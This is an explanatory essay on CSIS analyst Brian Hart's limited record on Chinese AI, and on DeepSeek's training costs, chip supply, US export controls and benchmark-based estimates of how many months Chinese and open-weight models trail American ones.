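# Brian Hart, DeepSeek and the measurement of China's AI capabilities

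## Brian Hart's public record on Chinese AI

Brian Hart is a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, and deputy director of its China Power Project. CSIS lists his research subjects as Chinese foreign and security policy, China's military and defense industry, Taiwan's security, US-China relations and Chinese technology policy. He also helps lead Hidden Reach, a CSIS initiative that uses satellite imagery and other open data to trace less noticed sources of Chinese influence. He previously did research at organizations including the Project 2049 Institute and Trivium China, and he holds a master's degree in China studies and international economics from Johns Hopkins University.

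Technology comes last in that list of subjects, and artificial intelligence is a small part of it. Two items make up most of his known record on Chinese AI: a report on robotics that he wrote with five colleagues in February 2026, and a podcast that he co-hosted in September 2025, in which the guest brought up the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. A search of his publications, podcasts and press mentions turned up no assessment by Hart of DeepSeek, of what its models cost to train, or of how far China trails the United States in AI. The search was a limited one, and CSIS counts 96 press items for him, so he may well have said something on the subject to a reporter. (Melanie Hart of the Atlantic Council, who testified on DeepSeek in January 2025, is a different person.)

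Hart's work in 2026 has mostly been on military and security topics. He has co-written pieces on China's base in Djibouti, possible Chinese intelligence sites in Cuba and a new Chinese aircraft carrier. Reporters mostly cite him on Taiwan and the war in Iran. Between late February and late October he had one credit on CSIS's *ChinaPower* podcast, for an episode about Xi Jinping's purges of the military. His closest work to AI hardware was a podcast in May on gallium, a metal that chipmakers use and whose supply China dominates.

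### DeepSeek and the reaction of January 2025

Much of the argument about Chinese AI since early 2025 stems from two DeepSeek models. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, co-founded in 2015. In CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Gregory Allen, who directs the think tank's Wadhwani AI Center, attributes the company's success partly to its origins in a hedge fund. Firms that trade by algorithm often own and run their own data centers and use machine learning to develop investment strategies. High-Flyer already ranked as the top Chinese hedge fund in 2019. DeepSeek therefore started with people who knew how to run large computing systems, which most start-ups have to learn.

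In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. V3 scored close to the most capable American models of the time on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks used to compare models. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 performed roughly as well as o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI had first shown in September 2024.

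The surprise had a lot to do with chips. Training a large model takes a great deal of compute, or computing power, which is measured in chips, chip-hours or arithmetic operations. Developers train models on AI chips, also called GPUs, which do many calculations in parallel. Nvidia's H100 was the standard one. Since October 2022, US export controls had limited sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and Nvidia had responded by selling Chinese buyers a reduced version, the H800. DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3 on H800s for a sum that looked tiny compared with American budgets.

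Within a week of R1's release, DeepSeek's chatbot app passed ChatGPT to become the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 percent, erasing nearly $600 billion of market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company in US history. Investors reasoned that if a laboratory could match the leading models with fewer and weaker chips, the world might need fewer of Nvidia's best ones. Others concluded that cheaper AI would be used more, which would increase demand for chips.

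The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957 that shocked Americans into a space race, and many people took up the phrase. It fit the mood but not the technology, because OpenAI had reached that level before DeepSeek. R1 changed people's estimates of the lag between an American model reaching a given level of performance and a Chinese model matching it. Within days, OpenAI also said it had signs of distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. If DeepSeek did rely on American models in that way, R1 would be weaker evidence that the company could have reached the same point alone.

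China specialists and technology scholars had to respond quickly. In a conversation published by the Hoover Institution, Amy Zegart, a scholar of technology and national security, recalled that DeepSeek had “created a deep freak” and that when she saw the press coverage, she first thought it could not be the full story. James Lindsay introduced the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek Upends AI Competition*, an interview with the cyber policy expert Adam Segal, by describing a disruption of the conventional wisdom about AI. In July, Carnegie Endowment (2025) still said that R1's release had transformed the global AI landscape overnight.

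At CSIS the main assessments of DeepSeek came from Allen and from Yasir Atalan, a data specialist there. Hart is not credited on either man's work. In *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have ‘narrowed’ AI gap with U.S*, a *Fortune* article published three days after Allen's report, Lim (2025) attributed to CSIS as a whole the view that it was unrealistic to expect an American lead of more than a year or two. Readers could easily mistake this for the view of everyone at CSIS who works on China. But Allen told the House science committee in testimony on DeepSeek that CSIS “does not take policy positions”, and he asked the members to treat his views as his own. The fact that Hart also works at CSIS is therefore not evidence of what he thinks about training costs.

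### The conversation with Dan Wang

Hart is known to have taken part in only one discussion that touched on DeepSeek, the September 4, 2025 episode of Pekingology, *China’s Quest to Engineer the Future*, which CSIS also ran on the ChinaPower podcast. Hart and Henrietta Levin, a senior fellow at CSIS, interviewed Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution about *Breakneck*, Wang's book on China as an “engineering state” and America as a “lawyerly society”.

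The transcript is machine-generated and has no speaker labels. Only the greeting and the sign-off, where the speaker thanks Levin by name, are certainly Hart's. He also seems, from the flow of the conversation, to have asked several of the questions on economics and technology. One was whether China's habit of building without much regard to profit would hurt it in long-term competition with the United States. The questioner noted that some Chinese scholars had begun to criticize the high-speed rail network as overbuilt. Another was a request for Wang to explain what he calls process knowledge. A third was how China had come to have perhaps the most innovative e-commerce in the world when the Communist Party prefers heavy industry to the virtual economy.

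These are a host's questions, and good hosts base their questions on the guest's book. Even if all of them were Hart's, none contains a claim about Chinese AI.

Wang made the remark about DeepSeek while answering the e-commerce question. In his model, China has a strong state and strong entrepreneurs, and the state does not always win. His first example was that the best electric cars came from BYD, a private firm, rather than the state-owned automakers. His second was DeepSeek. The state had made great efforts to lead in AI, but the success came from a hedge fund in Hangzhou, outside Beijing's favored circle, with officials “mostly following its lead” and trying to get close to it afterwards. This account of DeepSeek's origins fits well with Allen's account of the trading firm and its data centers, but it does not cover how good the models are or what they cost.

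Wang's wider argument bears on how China might catch up. He divides technology into tools, written instructions (patents, blueprints) and process knowledge, which is practical experience that can't be written down. A novice with a superb kitchen and an exact recipe may still get breakfast wrong. He says Shenzhen has an abundance of process knowledge because a worker there can assemble Apple phones one year and Huawei phones the next, then start a battery company in the third. America has been losing this knowledge; by his figure, its manufacturing employment has fallen by about a million since 2008. On basic research, he thinks American universities keep an edge in the most cited work, while Chinese researchers already lead in some parts of computer science and mathematics. He also says China still has to break the American “stranglehold on semiconductors”. His view of Chinese technology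 is fairly bullish, with a large exception for chips, which AI training depends on most.

### The robotics report

The closest Hart comes to giving a view on Chinese AI is a sentence or two in *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026), which CSIS published on February 12, 2026. Hart is the third of its six named authors. The paper lists five commercial reasons for the growth of China's robotics industry. The fourth is the country's “strong position in AI research and implementation”, which it describes as a somewhat recent advantage.

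That phrase rests on an argument about data. Language models could learn from the vast amount of text on the internet, but there is no comparable source of data on movement and space for robots. Companies must therefore collect it themselves, from robots at work or from related machines such as electric cars full of sensors. China has more robots at work than any other country, and in 2024 its factories installed 295,000 new industrial robots, more than the rest of the world combined. More deployment brings more data, which should improve vision-language-action models, which combine perception, reasoning and movement in one system. Better models make robots useful in more industries, which leads to more deployment. Grant-Chapman and colleagues conclude that Chinese firms have a decisive lead in gathering this data and that the lead will widen.

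In March 2025, Beijing also announced a state fund intended to steer $137 billion into AI and robotics start-ups over 20 years. China now makes 57 percent of its industrial robots at home, whereas a decade ago it imported nearly three quarters of its robots.

This probably doesn't tell us much about AI. The same authors write that the software for physical AI lags behind the machines, that people remotely control many of the humanoid robots in showy demonstrations, and that China's leading firms are at best years away from true autonomy. Their argument about data also has a gap. Most of the robots now in Chinese factories repeat the same welding, lifting or carrying in the same few places, and a million hours of one weld may not teach a model much about folding laundry. They treat the quantity of data as a quality in itself, which could turn out to be right, but they offer no test of it.

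Some of the numbers also need care. Grant-Chapman and colleagues warn that Chinese firms have reason to exaggerate their robot purchases to collect subsidies, and start-ups to inflate their orders. Their own figures for robot density conflict. They give China 166 robots per 10,000 factory workers in one place and 470 in another, against 295 in the United States, so whether China is ahead depends on which figure is used. The passage about America's "automation gap" uses the higher one. The installation figures, which most of the argument about demand relies on, do not have this problem.

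Hart and five co-authors published a report that cites China's strength in AI research and implementation as one driver of an industry. Nothing shows which of the six wrote that sentence. It doesn't measure China's strength or compare it with that of American laboratories, so it is consistent with China trailing by two months or by two years. The report does not discuss DeepSeek.

### What the China Power Project has aired

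Bonny Lin, the project's director, hosts CSIS's *ChinaPower* podcast, and Hart hosts only occasionally. CSIS names no host for two of the AI episodes below, and the opinions in all the episodes are the guests'. They still show the range of arguments that Hart's project has aired.

The most developed of them is that of Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who wrote *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. In *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, a CSIS episode from March 27, 2025, two months after the fall in Nvidia's shares, he argued that diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, determines which country leads. Most people assume instead that the country with the next breakthrough does. In Ding's view, the country that best spreads an innovation from its top firms to all the others gets the economic growth, and the power that comes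 with it.

Ding argues that diffusion depends more on large numbers of competent engineers than on a few brilliant ones, and he finds that more American than Chinese training institutions meet a baseline of quality. He thinks China has favored innovation and neglected broad technical education. On a podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, he said that China had ranked much higher on indicators of innovation capacity than on indicators of diffusion capacity. He therefore thinks the United States is better placed to diffuse AI, and that Washington should concentrate on “running fast” and spend less effort on restricting China's access to technology. He would widen the base of AI engineers and help small and medium-sized firms use AI.

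If Ding is right, DeepSeek matters less than investors thought, because a model that matches o1 is an innovation, and China was already good at innovation. His argument does not depend on DeepSeek being bad or expensive.

The robotics report describes what looks like exactly the diffusion that Ding finds lacking in China. Factory robots have spread very fast through Chinese industry, and lately into textiles and food processing, with installations in food processing up 86 percent in 2024. Ding could fairly reply that large factories are a special case, because big manufacturers with long production runs are the easiest customers to reach, and that AI also has to get into clinics, law offices and small firms. In Sinica Podcast's *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, Kaiser Kuo asked him whether powerful technology companies and a new enthusiasm for open source might at last be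 closing China's shortfall. The disagreement is about how many ordinary Chinese and American firms use AI for real work, which can be measured, though not by testing a frontier model.

Ding's advice on restrictions is also in some tension with what other guests had said on the same podcast. According to CSIS's summary of an earlier episode, Allen said that China had responded to the chip controls by acquiring foreign technology and evading the restrictions, but still could not make the crucial chipmaking equipment. On that view, the controls restrict equipment that China cannot quickly replace. Another guest, Ryan Fedasiuk, had studied the companies that supply AI to the Chinese military and found that only a small portion of them fell under American export controls or sanctions. Military AI is where Hart's main field overlaps with the study of Chinese AI.

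The day after the robotics report came out, the project returned to the subject in CSIS's *China’s Embodied AI*, a conversation with Hugh Grant-Chapman, the report's first author, and William Hannas. Hannas is lead analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a former CIA officer. CSET's *China’s Embodied AI* (2026) defines embodied AI as AI “integrated with physical agents, such as robots and drones”. The two guests discussed why Chinese researchers see it as a critical pathway toward advanced intelligence. CSET says China is interested in embodied AI partly for commercial reasons and partly as a route to artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human ability across most kinds of task.

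This is a contested bet, since the leading American laboratories have got very far with systems that have no body. But if the Chinese researchers are even partly right, a comparison of chatbots would miss some of what China is building, and the factory data would be more valuable than it now looks.

Lin hosted the project's 2026 conversation about a Chinese frontier model, CSIS's *China’s Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 and Open AI Strategy*, on July 30. Her guest was Ngor Luong, a policy analyst at the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, who spoke in a personal capacity. They discussed the rise of Kimi K3, from the start-up Moonshot AI, and Luong's paper on how China's policy of releasing models openly reinforces its industrial dominance. Luong also discussed the spread of Chinese models around the world. Ding uses "diffusion" to mean a technology's spread through a country's own economy,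 so he would not count a developer in Jakarta downloading Kimi K3.

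## What DeepSeek's training costs and chips show

The $5.6 million figure that unsettled investors in January 2025 comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the hours its H800 chips had run by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and never presented it as the full cost of building V3.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
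| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Pre-training is the long stage in which a model learns to predict text. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Context extension enabled the model to handle longer documents, and post-training made it a usable assistant using worked examples and rewards for good answers.

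The arithmetic is consistent. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s processed a trillion tokens in 3.7 days, or 180,000 chip-hours. At that pace, 14.8 trillion tokens take about 54 days and 2.664 million chip-hours, as in the table.

DeepSeek stated that the sum leaves out its earlier research and its trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. Because the sum is based on chip rent, it also excludes researchers' salaries and the purchase of the chips. In his December 2025 Senate testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen put the price of leading AI chips at $25,000 to $60,000 each. Even at the low end, 2,048 chips would cost about $51 million, nine times DeepSeek's sum. DeepSeek also used a model from its R1 series to teach V3 to reason during post-training, and the 5,000 chip-hours reported for that stage are unlikely to include the computing used to build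 the R1 model.

Allen's March 2025 report for CSIS described the $5.6 million as the cost of the final pre-training run only, and listed post-training among the costs left out. The table shows that the figure includes post-training. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) made the same mistake in *DeepSeek Debates*, a much-quoted analysis from the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis. The mistake matters little because everything besides pre-training comes to $248,000, about 4 percent of the total. Allen is still right on his main point, that DeepSeek was open about what it had counted and other people treated the number as something else.

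### How much computing V3 took

The dollar figure depends on a rent that DeepSeek chose, so the number of arithmetic operations is a better measure of the work. A standard rule of thumb gives it:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each token, every active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then runs backwards through the network to work out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much, or four more operations. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, so the smaller number goes into the formula:

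6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

This averages roughly 340 trillion operations per second on each chip over the pre-training hours. That rate is plausible, since it is about a third of the H800's rated speed in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic and a sixth of its rated speed in faster 8-bit arithmetic.

Two other estimates are similar. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), Zhao, Deng and colleagues, who work at DeepSeek, counted about 250 billion operations per token, which implies 3.7 × 10^24 in all. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas for language models to estimate 2.9 × 10^24 operations and 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. Its dollar estimate was about half of DeepSeek's because it assumed lower computing prices. These estimates start from DeepSeek's own description of the model, so they can't prove that the run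 happened exactly as described, but they do show that the final run for a model of this design doesn't require a large, undisclosed stock of chips.

### Where the savings came from

The largest saving came from using only part of the network for each token. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its layers contain many small sub-networks called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and picks the eight with the highest scores, which are used alongside one expert that processes every token. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token, takes 2,448 billion operations per token, about ten times as many as training V3.

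Routers tend to send too much work to a few experts, and the other chips sit idle until those experts' chips finish. Engineers usually counter this with a penalty during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable bonus to each expert's score, lowering it after each training step if the expert had too much work and raising it if the expert had too little.

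DeepSeek also did most of its multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed of 16-bit arithmetic and halves the memory the numbers occupy. Eight bits cover a narrow range, so one very large value can reduce the precision of every number scaled with it. To limit the rounding error, DeepSeek rescaled the numbers in small groups, moved running totals into 32-bit form at short intervals, and kept sensitive parts such as the router in higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit version's.

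While a model writes, it stores data about every earlier token in its attention memory to avoid recomputing it. V3 compresses this data to 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. The compression makes V3 much cheaper to serve to users, especially on long documents, but it probably did little to lower the $5.6 million training cost.

An H800 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, but its connections to other chips are slower. This particularly hurts a mixture-of-experts model like V3, because tokens have to travel between chips to reach their experts. Without countermeasures, V3's chips would have spent about as long communicating as calculating. DeepSeek wrote software that does both at once and limited each token to experts on at most four servers. The analyst Ben Thompson, whom the CSIS report cites, takes this as strong evidence that DeepSeek did use H800s. That seems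 right, because a team with plenty of H100s would have had much less reason to do this work.

Allen calls DeepSeek's efficiency the continuation of a known trend. Patel and colleagues wrote that leading American laboratories had trained with 8-bit numbers for some time, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by about a factor of four each year. They also wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-2024 model with which DeepSeek compared V3, cost tens of millions of dollars to train. On these rough numbers, V3 looks somewhat more efficient than the trend, though the cost figures for the two models may not cover the same things.

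### What R1 added

DeepSeek published no training cost for R1 in January 2025, and Patel and colleagues suspected that it was hiding how many chips it had. The version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) published in *Nature* that September put the cost at $294,000, for 147,000 H800 chip-hours at the same rent of $2 an hour. Of those hours, 101,000 went to R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, 5,000 to producing training examples, and 41,000 to R1 itself.

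DeepSeek built R1 on top of V3, so the $294,000 adds to the earlier sum, for a total of about $5.9 million. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained this, but a reader who saw only a headline such as The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* could easily conclude that training a frontier model from scratch costs $294,000.

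If the disclosure is accurate, turning V3 into a reasoning model took about 5 percent of the compute used to train V3. That is evidence against a huge hidden final run. It doesn't establish how much DeepSeek spent developing the reasoning model, because the table omits the company's earlier trials of its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model using older A100 chips.

### How many chips DeepSeek has

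Patel and colleagues believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. They estimated its spending at about $1.6 billion on servers and another $944 million to operate them. The Hopper generation includes several quite different chips. They counted about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and said DeepSeek had orders for many more H20s, a later version for China with much less processing power. DeepSeek shares all of this hardware with High-Flyer, which also uses it for trading.

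The estimate is weaker than its later use suggests. Allen, who repeated it along with a server cost of $1.63 billion, described the sources as anonymous. He wrote that DeepSeek had 30,000 H20s, whereas Patel and colleagues had written of orders for them. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, but heise online's *DeepSeek* suggested that he may have confused H100s with Hopper chips in general. The difference matters legally because Nvidia was never allowed to sell the H100 to China.

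The smaller estimates of DeepSeek's chip supply are better supported. The *Financial Times* reported that by mid-2022 High-Flyer had more than 10,000 A100s and had spent about $180 million on two data centers. At the time, only four other Chinese companies had that many A100s. With the 2,048 H800s as well, DeepSeek was already a well-equipped laboratory, whether or not the 50,000 figure is correct.

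The $5.6 million and $1.6 billion figures don't contradict each other. The $5.6 million is a notional rent on 2,048 chips for about two months, while the $1.6 billion is a guess at the cost of everything DeepSeek and its parent own or have ordered. A newcomer's cost to repeat DeepSeek's work would be much closer to $1.6 billion, because the newcomer must also pay for failed experiments.

### The dispute over export controls

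People on both sides of the argument over export controls cite DeepSeek. Angela Zhang, a law professor, argued that the restrictions had spurred China's engineers to innovate, leading directly to its gains in efficiency. The Cipher Brief raised a longer-term concern that the controls have “supercharged” China's drive to make its own chips. If that is right, each tightening of the rules delays China a little but also makes it a stronger competitor.

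Allen explains in the CSIS report that the October 2022 export rules restricted only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and connection speed, so Nvidia could comply by slowing the connections without reducing processing power. American officials had expected a redesign to take years, but Nvidia converted A100s into a legal version by blowing fuses already built into them, and the H800 needed only minor re-engineering. The US government closed the gap in October 2023. In the intervening year, Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China, not all of it for AI. According to The Decoder, Nvidia confirmed that it had delivered the H800s used for R1 before the restrictions took effect.

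This is a strong reply. V3 shows what a very good team could do with chips close to the best of 2023, so it is weak evidence of how such a team would manage under a ban that worked.

Allen also argues that efficiency helps whoever has more chips. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies can use them on far larger clusters. In early 2025, Elon Musk's xAI had 200,000 H100s in one place. Companies everywhere were already trying to become more efficient before the controls, because it saves money.

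One of Allen's supporting points is weaker. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said that Chinese companies needed two to four times the computing power to get the same results, and Allen attributes this to using H800s instead of H100s. But elsewhere in the report he cites reporting that the H800 was so close to the H100 that hardly anyone bothered to smuggle H100s. The two claims are hard to reconcile, and V3's engineering fits the second better.

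On self-sufficiency, Allen told the Senate that China came to dominate solar cells without American export controls to provoke it, and that the memory-chip maker YMTC began replacing American suppliers in 2019, when no significant controls applied to it. The solar example is a good one, but YMTC is mixed evidence because, by Allen's own account, the company acted out of fear of future controls after Washington's action against the telecoms company ZTE in 2018.

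### Chips in 2025 and 2026

If China could make enough good chips at home, the controls would matter much less. Allen's sources told CSIS in early 2025 that SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's Ascend AI chips, planned to process 50,000 silicon wafers a month by the end of that year. Each wafer holds about 80 Ascend dies, but only a fifth of them worked fully. Each Ascend 910C needs two working dies, and about three quarters of the chips survived assembly. Huawei would have received about 300,000 chips a month if SMIC had made nothing else, but Allen thought this unlikely because Huawei also needs the capacity for phones and other equipment. Huawei also had more than 2 million dies it had obtained from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through shell companies.

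Later estimates are much less favorable to Huawei. Feith (2026), in testimony to the Senate banking committee in June, cited an IFP projection that American production in 2026 would equal about 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips and Huawei's would equal 62,000 to 160,000, or 1 to 2 percent of the American total. David Feith was arguing for tighter controls, and Huawei's count of physical chips would be higher because a B300 does the work of several Ascends. Still, Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reported that in September the company brought forward its next training chip by nine months and admitted that supply could not keep up with demand.

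ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) relayed a more triumphant claim from Huawei's Eric Xu that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. He may well be right, but two governments have kept Nvidia mostly out of that market, so Huawei could outsell it there without selling an enormous number of chips.

American policy has meanwhile gone back and forth. Feith recounts that the Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025, allowed it again in July, and in December approved sales of the H200, a much stronger Hopper chip. Members of Congress from both parties objected. In July 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible and under scrutiny from both Washington and Beijing. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import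 licenses* (James, 2026), but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China.

Nvidia's sales to China then jumped, reaching $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At Allen's price range, that quarter's sales would be between 40,000 and 96,000 chips, perhaps more than DeepSeek's whole supposed stock. On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these products but did not explain why.

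Those purchases are better evidence of a shortage than anything executives say, because companies that had found a way to do without the chips would be unlikely to spend $2.4 billion on them in a quarter. Liang said in July 2024 that money had never been the problem and that “bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem”. In May 2025 a Tencent vice-president, Wang Qi, called limited computing resources the most severe problem, and Feith reported similar complaints from Alibaba. Executives who trail their competitors have a reason to blame a chip shortage, just as Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a reason to call China “nanoseconds behind” while he was lobbying to sell there.

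The evidence mostly favors Allen's side. V3's design cut the computation per token about tenfold compared with Llama's, but the projection that Feith cited implies a forty- to hundredfold difference in chip production, and American laboratories can copy the design. One large qualification is that a laboratory doesn't need a large share of world chip production to train one good model. V3 was trained on 2,048 chips, and China has several times that many. The shortage matters more for the experiments that precede a model and for serving the model to the public. When users flooded in after R1's release, DeepSeek suffered outages and stopped accepting new sign-ups. It blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thinks it had run out of computing capacity.

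## How far Chinese models trail US models

DeepSeek's claim to have matched OpenAI rested mostly on tests it ran itself. *DeepSeek-R1* compared R1 with the December 2024 version of o1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, published a month earlier, compared V3 with the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Only R1 and o1 are reasoning models, so it makes sense to read each pair separately. Every score is a percentage.

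| Benchmark | R1 | o1 | V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8 | 79.2 | 39.2 | 16.0 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 97.3 | 96.4 | 90.2 | 78.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 71.5 | 75.7 | 59.1 | 65.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 49.2 | 48.9 | 42.0 | 50.8 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 53.3 | 61.7 | 49.6 | 45.3 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 28.4 |

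R1 and o1 tied in mathematics. The AIME, an American school competition, had 30 problems in 2024, so R1's lead of 0.6 percentage points is less than a fifth of a problem. The two models were also close in contest programming, with ratings of 2,029 and 2,061 on the Codeforces scale. But o1 did better in science and code editing, and much better on factual questions.

These scores are good evidence that R1 could solve hard problems with checkable answers about as often as o1, but weaker evidence about anything else. DeepSeek wrote that R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator, and that it had done little of this kind of training on software engineering. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because access to o1 from mainland China was difficult, so the table compares R1 under DeepSeek's test conditions with o1 under OpenAI's.

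A model can also score well because the test questions were in its training data. DeepSeek removed training text that shared ten consecutive words with a test question or its solution, including about six million passages in mathematics alone. It admitted that this method can't detect paraphrases. The AIME took place early in 2024 and V3's training data ran to July, so the data could have included reworded solutions.

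Blind votes are harder to prepare for. On Chatbot Arena, users compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one, and the site turns the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. On January 24, 2025, R1 tied for first place with o1 and a Google model after the ratings were adjusted for style. This result independently supports DeepSeek's claim, although voters mostly judge answers to the kinds of questions they think to ask.

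V3's scores are more uneven. It was far ahead of Claude in mathematics but behind it in science and in fixing software. This is probably partly because DeepSeek trained V3 on examples from an R1-series model. In a trial on the older V2.5, such examples raised the MATH-500 score from 74.6 to 83.2 and roughly doubled the length of the answers. DeepSeek ended its V3 report by warning that research aimed at a fixed set of benchmarks “may create a misleading impression of the model capabilities”.

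### Turning scores into months

To estimate the lag in months, an analyst takes a Chinese model's score, finds the first US model that scored at least as high, and measures the time between the two releases.

In an invented example, one American model scores 60 on March 1 and a better one scores 70 on June 1. A Chinese model then scores 60 on August 1. An American model first reached 60 on March 1, so the lag is five months. If the Chinese model had scored 61, the first American model to reach that score would have been the one from June, and the lag would have been two months. One point changes the lag by three months because the American record rises in steps.

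Raschka (2026) used this method in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* and put R1 130 days behind at its release. R1 came out on January 20, 2025, 130 days after OpenAI released its preview of o1 on September 12, 2024. DeepSeek's own table shows R1 level with the December version of o1, which would make the lag about five weeks. Both figures are defensible, though the first is almost four times the second.

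The measured lag also depends on which Chinese model is compared. SemiAnalysis scored models on four benchmarks, set the best result of each era to 100 and averaged the four. V3 roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o, with 94.1 against 95.5. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and V3 in December, a lag of seven months. DeepSeek released R1 less than four weeks after V3.

The lag also grows by a day every day until the next Chinese release, so a lag measured on the day of a release will nearly always be shorter than one measured some weeks later.

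### The estimates from May 2025 to December 2026

In one of the earlier estimates after R1, the security company Recorded Future estimated that Chinese models were three to six months behind American ones and that the lag was shortening. Its report, *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), published that May, combined Elo ratings, benchmark results and the views of industry experts. The estimate is more an informed judgment than a calculation, and its wide range reflects that. The analysts thought Chinese models might outperform American ones at times or in some sectors, but that China was unlikely to take a lasting lead in AI by 2030.

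Most later estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which only their developers can run. These estimates are still relevant to China because the best open-weight models have mostly been Chinese. The research group Epoch AI has published several, collected in its *Open-weight models*. In October 2025 it found that open-weight models lagged by about three months on average. In May 2026 it found a lag of four months, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The average gap since January was 8 points on that index, which Epoch AI said was similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

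Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, called it the closest that open models had come to the frontier since DeepSeek's R1. He thought the two achievements were different in kind, because DeepSeek had switched to reasoning models extremely quickly, whereas Moonshot had applied known methods well at a large scale, with far fewer resources than its American rivals. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Raschka's common scale put K3 95 days behind, a larger gap than a reader might infer from those results.

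Cybersecurity tests showed longer lags. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that they performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, depending on whether the test used narrow tasks or longer exercises on simulated networks. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months AISI measured through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

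In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of 4.4 months from data on task length. The evaluator METR records how long a task takes a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla fitted trend lines to these lengths for open and closed models. With the closed models' task length doubling every 5.5 months, a lag of 4.4 months means that they can handle tasks longer by a factor of

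2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

The open models' task length doubles every 3.9 months by the same fit. If both trends held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Two fitted lines seem like weak evidence for that forecast, and Mozilla advocates open AI, though its estimate of the lag agrees with Epoch's.

On October 16, Epoch published Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which reported that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on a cybersecurity version of the index, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch also found a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test in which models answer questions about 60 photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

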